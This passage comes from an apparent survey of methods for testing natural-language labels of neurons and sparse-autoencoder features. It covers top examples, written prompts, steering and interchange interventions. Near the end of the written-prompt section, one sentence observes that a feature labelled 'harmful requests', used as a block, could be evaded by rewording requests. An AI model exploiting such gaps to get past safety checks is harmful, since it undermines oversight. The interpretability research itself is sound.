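These neurons may be polysemantic, with each collection bringing out one of their meanings. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold of 0.04 for both concepts within one collection. That check is too strict to rule it out. The score is shared area divided by total area, so a rare concept will score low even if the neuron responds to every instance of it. Suppose a neuron's active regions cover 1,000 units of area, 900 of them on pool tables and 20 on horses, and there are no other horses in the collection. The neuron responds to every horse, but "horse" scores only 20/1,000, or 0.02. How common a concept is can differ greatly between collections. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. The method also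 uses a neuron's strongest activations in whatever collection it is given, so if there are no pool tables, the strongest activations will be on something else, which may supply the label.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a labelling collection that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained version reproduced 75.7 per cent of them with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal, so neither collection was a close substitute for the training pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this study and the BERT one as evidence that methods for explaining networks through concepts are statistically fragile.

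### Reading below the top of the range

Even with a single collection, researchers can learn more by reading passages on which the component is only weakly active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a very small one-layer language model. They divided each component's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from every interval. An annotator who didn't know which components were features and which were neurons scored 412 intervals for how well they fitted a single hypothesis. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant the annotator could not think of any hypothesis.

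This is better evidence for labels than a pattern in the top examples, but it also showed that labels fit weak activations less well than strong ones. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the model's training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script accounts for 98 per cent of tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25 per cent of those on which the feature is barely active. The label "Arabic script" is therefore almost always right for the strongest activations but usually wrong for the weakest.

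Bricken and colleagues reply that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most. This is a good argument for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the next-token scores is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that the argument rests on conjecture for larger models. Later layers could amplify a weak activation, as happened in some of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features keep their advantage over neurons in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, where random SAE features received significantly higher automated ratings for specificity than neurons did.

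*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a few extreme values can distort equal intervals, or any other scale based on the maximum. If a feature reaches 100 on one token and never exceeds 8 on any other, ten equal intervals put all the other tokens in the lowest one and hide the differences among them. The paper instead divides each feature's activations into bins adapted to that feature, draws one example from each of three bins, and asks a language model to rank the three by strength using only the label. A label that covers only the strongest examples does little to help the model rank the weaker ones.

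Examples that activate a component weakly sometimes show a related concept that its label leaves out. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated pictures that activate one image feature at different strengths. The weaker pictures had green surfaces and line markings, like a tennis court, often without a ball. The strongest pictures consistently had a tennis ball, even when the surroundings varied, and on their own would suggest the label "tennis ball". This is one example with generated pictures, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are.

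Careful reading reduces these errors but does not rule them out. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters accepted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and in random examples from lower in the activation range. They still warned that they might have been overconfident about features that were actually polysemantic.

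### Cues that the model really learned

Some strange patterns come from the model itself, not from the text used to label its components. If a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data, a label that names the shortcut is correct, however odd it looks. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. The feature exists because the training text contains so many scientific citations, and a second model trained on the same text had an almost identical feature.

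Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights, to see how much structure could come from the text alone. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", so a feature can have a sensible label even when the model has learned nothing. The researchers couldn't make much sense of the remaining features and concluded that the trained model's richer features reflect what it had learned.

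A label that exposes a learned shortcut can be very useful. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) labelled neurons with short logical formulas that joined concepts from a fixed list with AND, OR and NOT. One of their networks classified a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. According to its label, one neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence, and its output weights pushed the network towards "contradiction".

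Mu and Andreas used this label to write an input that the network would get wrong. The original pair was "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and "The ladies are cooking", and the network correctly answered that the second sentence follows from the first. They changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The new sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but the network answered "contradiction". In another pair, adding "near a couch" caused the same mistake, as the label of a neuron for couch-related words had suggested.

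A "copy-paste" adversarial example is one that a person can make by inserting a word or part of a picture into an input. In an image network, a neuron that responded to non-blue water contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole". Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in that network and many others trained on the same pictures, so the shortcut probably came from the training data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made the first network answer "clean room" but did not have this effect on the others, which suggests a quirk of that one network.

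These results also suggest that an easily labelled neuron is not necessarily a sign of a well-functioning network. In the sentence network, the better a neuron's label fitted, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). Simple rules about words are easy to label but are a poor way to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The image network showed a weaker, opposite relation (0.31).

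Mu and Andreas built their adversarial examples by hand, so the examples show that such edits can work, but not how often. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the labelled neuron caused the change, because a new word affects many neurons. Their formulas, like Network Dissection's labels, can only use concepts marked in the labelling collection, so Mu and Andreas warn against treating the lack of a label for some bias as proof that the network doesn't have it.

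### Whether a broader collection is enough

Researchers now usually label components using much more varied text than Quora questions or novels. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that such variety helps protect their results from the BERT illusion. They used the Pile, a public collection that combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. For each of 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head, the top examples came from at least two of these sources, and for 36 of the pairs, from four or more. They also chose neurons whose output weights closely match one token, and argue that such neurons probably do the same job wherever they fire.

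Both points have some merit, but a neuron that always promotes the word "go" could still respond to different things in code and in novels, and most labels describe what a component responds to. Combining several collections also does not guarantee varied top examples. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped for only 38 per cent of the pairs of collections. For all the other pairs, the top ten sentences in the combined text would come from one collection, and a reader would see one clean pattern. Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text, and they did not study weaker activations. Taking the top examples from each collection separately would be a better safeguard than taking them from the combined text.

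Even comparing examples from different text collections can't do much for rare features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as responding to third-person singular verbs, but that actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A collection with few film titles would contain hardly any examples of it.

Paulo and colleagues found that many features of Gemma 2 9B were less active on RedPajama, a large collection of web text, than on the Pile, but those that were active were about equally interpretable on both. This doesn't mean that a feature would get the same label on both, since neuron 221 also had a clear pattern in each collection it was read on. To test that, researchers would have to label the same features on each collection and use each label to predict activations on the other. Comparing labels from different publications wouldn't test it because,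 as *FADE* (2025) notes, labelling studies differ in the number of examples they give the explainer as well as in the text they use.

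## New prompts written to test a label

If a text collection has few passages that would expose a wrong label, researchers can write some. They take the label literally and count two kinds of error: the labeled part of the network is inactive on text that fits the label, or active on text that doesn't.

### Three hundred well-scored neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied this design to the labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the 1,700 or so whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8 (the top 0.6 per cent). For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each. Over 95 per cent of these sentences were valid when checked by hand, and most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, which a simple program could handle instead. To look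 for the opposite error, the researchers searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fitted the label.

Precision, the share of label-fitting sentences that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating sentences that fitted the label, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired labels and neurons. The labels therefore carried real information, but on average about a third of the sentences that fitted a label did not activate its neuron.

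One neuron had the label "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron had the label "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots". It fired on Raspberry Pi, a small computer, but not on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It also fired in a sentence about a restraining order.

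Defenders of the labels can object that the test counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. OpenAI claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity, and weak activations often fit a label less well. A higher threshold would probably have improved recall, but it could not have improved precision, because even fewer of the sentences that fit the label would have counted as active.

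Labels with higher original scores did no better on the new test. The correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 original scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide a correlation, but the score would still not have helped anyone choose among these labels.

### How a half-wrong label gets a high score

The original score used only ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The label does well on the five top passages because they all contain "2000". It can lose points only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share n of all passages contains "2001", the probability of this is

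1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If n = 0.1 per cent, the chance of detecting that the label is wrong about one of the two years it names is about 0.5 per cent. In a test using sentences written for the purpose, half would contain "2001", so the label's precision would be 0.50.

Using more random passages doesn't solve the problem. With 100 of them, the chance of including "2001" rises to just under 10 per cent, but one wrong answer among 100 inactive passages lowers a detection score by only 0.005, which is too little to notice.

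### Three labels about coffee

Written prompts also let researchers keep a word and change what surrounds it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did this with SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. They tried words on their own and then with a few other words before or after them. Three features with labels about coffee behaved quite differently:

| Label | What the prompts revealed |
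|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Fires on "coffee" in any context, even among nonsense words |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | Fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Fires mainly on what follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not on "coffee" alone |

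The second feature depends on context roughly as its label suggests. The third feature fires on some text that its label doesn't describe and fails to fire on some text that the label does describe. Unlike the first feature, it needs a particular phrase to fire, which a reader could not have guessed from the label.

Other labels were wrong about the kind of thing the feature detects. A feature labelled "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fires on the word "exposure" in text about photography. A third is labelled "words related to coffee", but of the coffee terms Ronge and colleagues tried, it fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica".

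They also tested whether labels distinguish similar features. They took five features from one layer, all with labels about coffee or cafés, and chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have responded to its own terms more strongly than the other four did, after adjusting for differences in scale. Only two did. The comparison puts the drinks feature at a slight disadvantage, since terms like "Cold brew" and "Pinot Noir" lack the "cup of" it needs to respond.

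Ronge and colleagues say their examples are not representative, and some of the features did match their labels. One labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" fired on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and one for the phrase "would have" fired most strongly on that phrase. The coffee examples therefore show that such failures exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are.

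### Unreliable features with accurate labels

When a feature doesn't fire on a sentence written to test its label, the label may be wrong, or it may describe the feature's examples accurately while the feature misses a lot of similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by leaving the label out of the test. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

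They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But among 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If the passages were independent, a feature that fires on 70 per cent of such text would fire on half or fewer of the ten about 15 per cent of the time. It would fire on a fifth or fewer only about once in 600 tests, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

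Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini could also have produced low scores. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people several real examples for a feature together with one more passage, without saying where it came from. People rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it. This suggests that most of the failures came from the features rather than from poor writing.

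Feature absorption is one known cause of such failures. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, so a general feature such as "math" may stay off when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. The label "math" would still fit all of the general feature's examples, and a reader could not tell from them that algebra was missing. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

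These figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features the researchers sampled from the dictionary. They dropped features that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens or that often stopped firing when the passage was cut down to ten tokens on either side. The second filter probably removed many features that depend on distant context, for which a short label is most likely to mislead.

In a preliminary result, the new passages became less likely to activate a feature when the researchers added the feature's automatic label to the 15 examples. Based on the samples they looked at, the researchers thought that some labels were too general and imprecise, so GPT-4.1-mini wrote text that fitted the label but didn't activate the feature.

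### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Labels for abstract behaviour are harder to test than labels about coffee, because text that shows the behaviour usually has its own vocabulary. Several research groups have searched for "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions and on other text, then picking the features that differ most. But step-by-step solutions often contain words like "wait" and "let", so this method would also pick a feature that only detects one of those words.

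Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favour such words. They represent a model's activation during reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. Their strengths are a and b. The variation is spread evenly over m directions, so its typical size along any one of them is b/√m. The dictionary contains all the correct directions, at right angles to each other. The SAE's coefficients minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. The solution shrinks the size of each coefficient by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that.

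Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, so that each coefficient shrinks by 0.25. The cue keeps 0.75 of its strength, or 56 per cent of its squared strength. If the reasoning is spread over 4 directions, its typical size along each is 0.5, and the SAE keeps on average 42 per cent of the reasoning's squared strength. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1. Only about one of the 100 coefficients then remains nonzero, and the SAE keeps roughly 0.2 per cent. The cue's strength has not changed, so the cue now makes up most of what the SAE keeps.

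The calculation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is close to the claim in dispute. Ma and colleagues accept that their model is simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

Those experiments covered 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. In nearly every configuration, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them, often just three, into 64-token stretches of ordinary text from the Pile. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the one with the strongest effect, measured as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation.

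In the 14 main configurations, inserting tokens raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, and of 23 to 66 per cent by at least 0.8, a large one. Across all 22 configurations, 43 to 96 per cent of features showed at least a small effect. Large effects were mostly in the newer models. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 per cent of features showed one. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens affected a typical stretch of text much less than the averages suggest.

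A feature that responds to "therefore" might also respond to reasoning, since the word often accompanies it. The second stage of the experiment gives better evidence on this, and it covered features that the inserted tokens had barely affected. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, used a feature's examples to propose a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

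One feature from Gemma 3 4B fired on passages such as "First, I should consider the importance of consistency". Gemini's hypothesis was that it detects first-person text with words like "effectively" and "thoroughly". As predicted, the feature fired on a sentence containing "I first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans". It did not fire on a plain version of a subtraction problem in which "Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4", so "reasoning" is clearly a bad label for it.

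Gemini examined 248 features in the main configurations and classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. This result is less striking because few labels of any kind would pass such an extensive search for errors. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could write five candidates for each kind of error in every round. Running the same search on features with simple labels such as "coffee" would show how many of those labels pass.

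The result also depends on what counts as reasoning. Many people would call one text in the "non-reasoning" group reasoning, since it gives a plan for reviewing a novel, with steps for identifying the author's objectives and considering the themes. One of the supposed paraphrases begins as a plain list of uses for machine learning in health care, with no visible steps. Ma and colleagues don't claim that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning. They say it may be spread over many features, or some features may respond to both cue words and reasoning.

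The choice of reasoning texts also affected which features became candidates. Ma and colleagues used one set of difficult mathematics problems and another of general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features from each set had only 11 to 32 in common.

### Repairing a label

A counterexample to a label can also help improve it. Gemini ended its search by writing a new description of each feature, based on all the prompts it had tried. For one supposed reasoning feature, it described a grammatical pattern in which a purpose ("To reach the ruins") is followed by ordered steps ("first", "then") and words like "need to". This pattern appears both in a plan for answering a question and in directions for hikers. Such a revision doesn't take long, since about three quarters of the searches that Ma and colleagues tabulate finished within two rounds.

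Lamsiyah and colleagues list ways to make labels testable, including revising them by counterexample, having agents run their own tests, and using adversarial inputs to probe the limits of a description. An agent can choose each new prompt based on earlier results. For the drinks feature in Llama, it might start by replacing the label "references to drinks" with "words after 'cup of' or 'drank'". It could then try "a cup of flour", to see whether the feature fires without a drink, and "she sipped her coffee", to see whether it fires without either phrase. If the feature fired on the flour but not on the coffee, the agent would keep the new label.

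Researchers should test each new label on new prompts, because it will fit the ones they used to write it. Otherwise, the label can become a list of past results that predicts little else. To measure how much a revision helps, they should compare the errors of the old and new labels on prompts they didn't use to write either one.

Some components may need several descriptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what it contributes to the model's output, and a feature could have one of each. A polysemantic component could also have a separate description for each kind of text that activates it. Adding a description never reduces the share of the component's activity that the descriptions cover, but it can add matches to text on which the component doesn't fire. A fair test therefore has to count both the activity the descriptions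 miss and the text they wrongly match.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tried keeping the label and using more neurons. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of neurons with similar labels, to predict whether text fitted the label under test. The average F1 was 0.60 with one neuron and 0.73 with 16. When they chose neurons from the layer at random, F1 was 0.29 with one neuron and 0.69 with 16, so most of the advantage of choosing neurons by their labels disappeared when the classifier used 16.

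*SAEVerbalizer* produces labels without using example passages, because labels based on them can be superficial, but its labels still need testing on text. *SAEExplainer* includes a test in which a language model reads a label and writes varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should activate the feature strongly. The model is told to make every sentence match the label unambiguously, so the test is a reasonable check on clear cases but leaves out borderline ones. It also can't show whether the feature fires on unrelated text.

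### How often the failing text occurs

The tester chooses how much each kind of prompt counts in a written test. Suppose "2000" appears in 0.3 per cent of real passages and "2001" in 0.1 per cent, and no passage contains both. The label "years 2000 and 2001" is then right for three quarters of the real passages that mention either year, although its precision in the written test was only 0.50. If the frequencies were reversed, it would be right for only a quarter. To estimate how often a label will fail in use, researchers would need to know how common each kind of prompt is in the text the model will receive.

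The reasoning counterexamples probably vary a lot in how closely they resemble text people actually write. Few people will ever write that they "comprehensively stocked" a break room, so that false alarm may hardly matter in practice. The plain version of the sticker problem is ordinary prose, and a feature that doesn't activate on it may well miss a lot of real reasoning.

Written prompts can also be less varied than they look. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, 28 per cent of pairs of generated passages shared a run of at least two tokens leading up to the point of activation, compared with 18 per cent of pairs of real examples. Ten generated passages may therefore amount to fewer than ten independent tests. Prompts written by hand can be unnatural in other ways. A single word, or a word among random letters, is unlike most text that a model receives, so the drinks feature's failure to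 activate on a bare "coffee" is weak evidence of how it behaves in an article about coffee.

How much a failure's frequency matters depends on how the label is used. Someone using a feature to find typical passages about coffee can tolerate a failure that occurs once in a million passages. But that rate is too high if a feature labelled "harmful requests" is used to block such requests, because people trying to get past it can reword their requests until the feature stays off.

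## Changing a labelled component and watching the output

A label can pass every test on new prompts and still describe information that the model never uses. For example, a neuron might be active on every year in a text even though no later part of the model uses it to predict what comes next. Antverg and Belinkov (2022) distinguished between the information a neuron encodes and the information the model uses. This distinction matters to anyone who uses labels to choose which components to edit, because editing information that the model doesn't use will have no effect.

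Researchers can test whether a model uses a component by ablation, steering or an interchange intervention. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates interchange interventions with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should continue with "2024". Suppose one of the model's neurons is labelled "years".

- If ablating the neuron stops the model from answering "2024", the neuron mattered, but the edit may simply have damaged the model.
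- Steering the neuron upwards should make the model write more about years, if the label also describes the neuron's effect.
- In an interchange intervention, the researcher first runs the model on another prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and records the neuron's activation. The researcher then puts that value into the run on the original prompt. If the neuron carries the year from the prompt to the answer, the model should now answer "2001".

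Damage to the model could produce many wrong answers but would rarely produce "2001", so getting that answer after an interchange is better evidence about what the neuron carries. If the model still answers "2024", the neuron did not carry the year in this task.

### Neurons chosen by label

The researchers used interchange interventions to test the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose six common concepts and wrote two tasks for each, since neurons with the same label can have different functions. For example, a neuron in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer compares two numbers. The researchers used only prompts that GPT-2 XL already answered correctly.

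| Concept | Share of all labels | One of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert 2 miles to kilometres |
| Verbs | 9% | Give the past tense of "play" |
| Locations | 4% | Name the capital of Canada |
| People's names | 1% | Continue a sentence about Alice with "she" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Name the day after Wednesday |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | Continue "the trees, which" with "were" |

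For each task, they made 256 random pairs of prompts and swapped the values of many neurons at once, from 1 per cent of a set up to all of it. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model then gave the answer that belonged to the other prompt. They chose the neurons by how well GPT-4's labels scored for the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept's tokens, or at random.

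On most tasks, choosing which neurons to edit by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, and choosing them by correlation worked far better than either. The only exception was numbers, where labels beat random choice but were still far behind correlation.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because the correlation method used activations on the test prompts themselves, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels from other text. Some concepts also had too few labels for a good test. The smallest group was 1 per cent of the neurons, but only 0.1 per cent of all labels were about plural endings. Unless those labels were concentrated in a few layers, most of the neurons in the "plural" group must have had labels about something else. This may partly explain why numbers, the concept with the most labels, were the exception. It doesn't explain the poor result for verbs, which had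 9 per cent of the labels.

The test may also have been too strict for some neurons with labels like "years". If a neuron fires equally on every year, its activation indicates that a year is present but not which one. Swapping its value between 2000 and 2023 would then change nothing, even though the label is right and the model may well use the neuron. This can't explain the whole gap, because the neurons chosen by correlation also responded to the concept's tokens, and swapping their values did change the answers.

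The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that correlated best with a concept accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, but that is still 1,280 of the 6,400 feed-forward neurons in a layer of GPT-2 XL. In middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect. Because the behaviour depends on so many neurons, a description of one neuron is a poor guide to it.

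### Labels made from the output

The usual labels describe the text that activates a component, so they unsurprisingly predict its effects badly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead made labels from the tokens a component promotes. They tested SAE features from three models and neurons from a fourth.

Their simpler method, VocabProj, relies on the way a model scores the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, u, and the token's score is the product of u with the final residual stream. If a feature with direction d has activation z, it adds z·d to the stream, which raises the token's score by about z(u·d). Computing u·d for every token therefore shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses directly. In matrix form, with the model's final normalisation included, the list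 of scores is

w = W × LayerNorm(d)

where each row of W is one token's vector. An explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, which may be why these labels described the output worse in early layers than in late ones.

The other method, TokenChange, includes the effect of the later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 short prompts, fixed the feature at a high activation and recorded the average change in each token's score. They gave the explainer the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. For Gemma 2 2B, both methods needed at least a hundred times less computation than collecting activating passages.

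A label based on the text that activates a feature and a label based on the effect of steering it can differ so much that a reader couldn't guess one from the other. One feature was active mainly on text about business and financial competition, but steering it made the model write about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

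Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored every label on two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge model read the label and three sets of text, one generated while steering the labelled feature and two generated while steering other features. The label passed if the judge picked the set from the labelled feature, which random guessing would do a third of the time.

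In the main results, labels from activating examples did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by large margins. The gap on the output test was much smaller in the additional results for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the output test.

| Evidence used for the label | Llama, feed-forward | GPT-2, residual stream | GPT-2, feed-forward |
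|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three, given to one explainer | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| Three separate labels joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

For the residual stream of GPT-2, the output-based labels were no better than the usual ones even on the output test. Most differences on that test are within the margins of error of two to three points for each score. The scores themselves are also low. If the judge recognised the right set for some features and guessed for the rest, a score of 50 per cent would mean that it recognised the right set for only a quarter of the features. The best score in the table, 55.5 per cent, would correspond to a third.

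Combining the evidence helped more consistently, especially on the input test. For the residual stream of GPT-2, giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence raised the pass rate from 44.4 to 60.4 per cent. Some of this gain may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more words to use, so the sentences are more likely to include one that activates the feature. On the output test, joining three separate labels sometimes worked better, perhaps because the judge could match short descriptions to the text more easily.

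They also compared VocabProj labels with the usual labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the VocabProj label was more general, and for another 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. So even when the usual label passed both tests, it often described the feature incompletely.

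Output-based labels can also describe features that never fired on the text collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote up to 1,600 prompts for each, based on the tokens it promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features and 9 per cent of the feed-forward ones. One feature with an output-based label about gaming fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and when the researchers steered it, the model wrote about games. However, 73 per cent of the successes came from a prompt with a single token after the start marker, which shows that the feature can fire but gives little evidence of what it responds to in ordinary text.

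VocabProj and TokenChange can only describe effects that show up as words, so they would probably give a misleading label to a feature that tracks a token's position in the text.

### Steering three coffee features, tennis and a pigeon

Ronge and colleagues steered many of the Llama 3.1 8B features whose activations they had tested. They set a coefficient for how much of a feature's direction to add, using negative values to suppress the feature. The feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as its label suggests. Given "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas without steering and about coffee with a coefficient of 2. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast.

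A user could not have learned from the labels that other features needed quite different strengths, or that the effect of steering depended on the layer. The feature for regret and sadness worked at a coefficient of 10, and the one for "would have" at 15. For "references to the effects of coffee on health", a coefficient of 5 produced mentions of coffee, 6 produced "a simple cup of hot tea" before any coffee, and 8 began to break the grammar. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers often did little. Features in layers 6, 19 and 29 all had the label "references to coffee", yet steering them had different effects.

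Steering a feature sometimes changed the output to something its label didn't name. The unsteered model named baseball as its favourite sport. Steering "mentions of tennis and related terms" at a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and it took a coefficient of 2 to change it to tennis. Steering "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon.

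These examples are weaker evidence than they may seem because Ronge and colleagues generated text by random sampling with one fixed seed. A slight change in the probabilities can turn "baseball" into "soccer" in a single sample even if the feature has nothing to do with soccer. They would need many samples at each strength to show that the feature promotes soccer. The robin is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared at all three strengths.

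Steering also confirmed some of the label errors that Ronge and colleagues had found with written prompts. One feature labelled "references to coffee" had fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Suppressing the feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings, a context the label doesn't cover. They conclude that steering depends on context as well as on layer and strength, but their systematic tests of context measured only activation. Their evidence that context affects steering comes from comparisons like this one.

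### Choosing features by the damage their removal does

If labels are an unreliable guide to steering, researchers can instead choose features by their measured effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues point out that *Scaling Monosemanticity* already contained evidence for this approach. In that paper, a low-compute estimate of a feature's effect on a prediction agreed with the results of ablation much better than the feature's activation strength did.

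The obvious way to apply this is to ablate each feature separately and keep those whose removal most worsens the model's predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that this method may select features that have no meaning of their own. In the middle layers of many models, a few tokens have such large activations that a single direction accounts for up to 99.9 per cent of the variation between tokens. SAEs often reconstruct this direction from dozens of features whose contributions in other directions cancel out. Ablating one of these features upsets the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point.

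The labels for the most damaging features were poor. In five models, the researchers labelled the 100 most damaging features and 100 random ones, then measured how often a scorer using the label ranked a passage that activates the feature above one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. When a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them, each model's average was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the most damaging features and between 0.72 and 0.81 for the random ones. With the roles reversed, the ranges were 0.59 to 0.67 and 0.70 to 0.79. The choice of model to write the labels therefore accounts for part of the gap, but not all of it.

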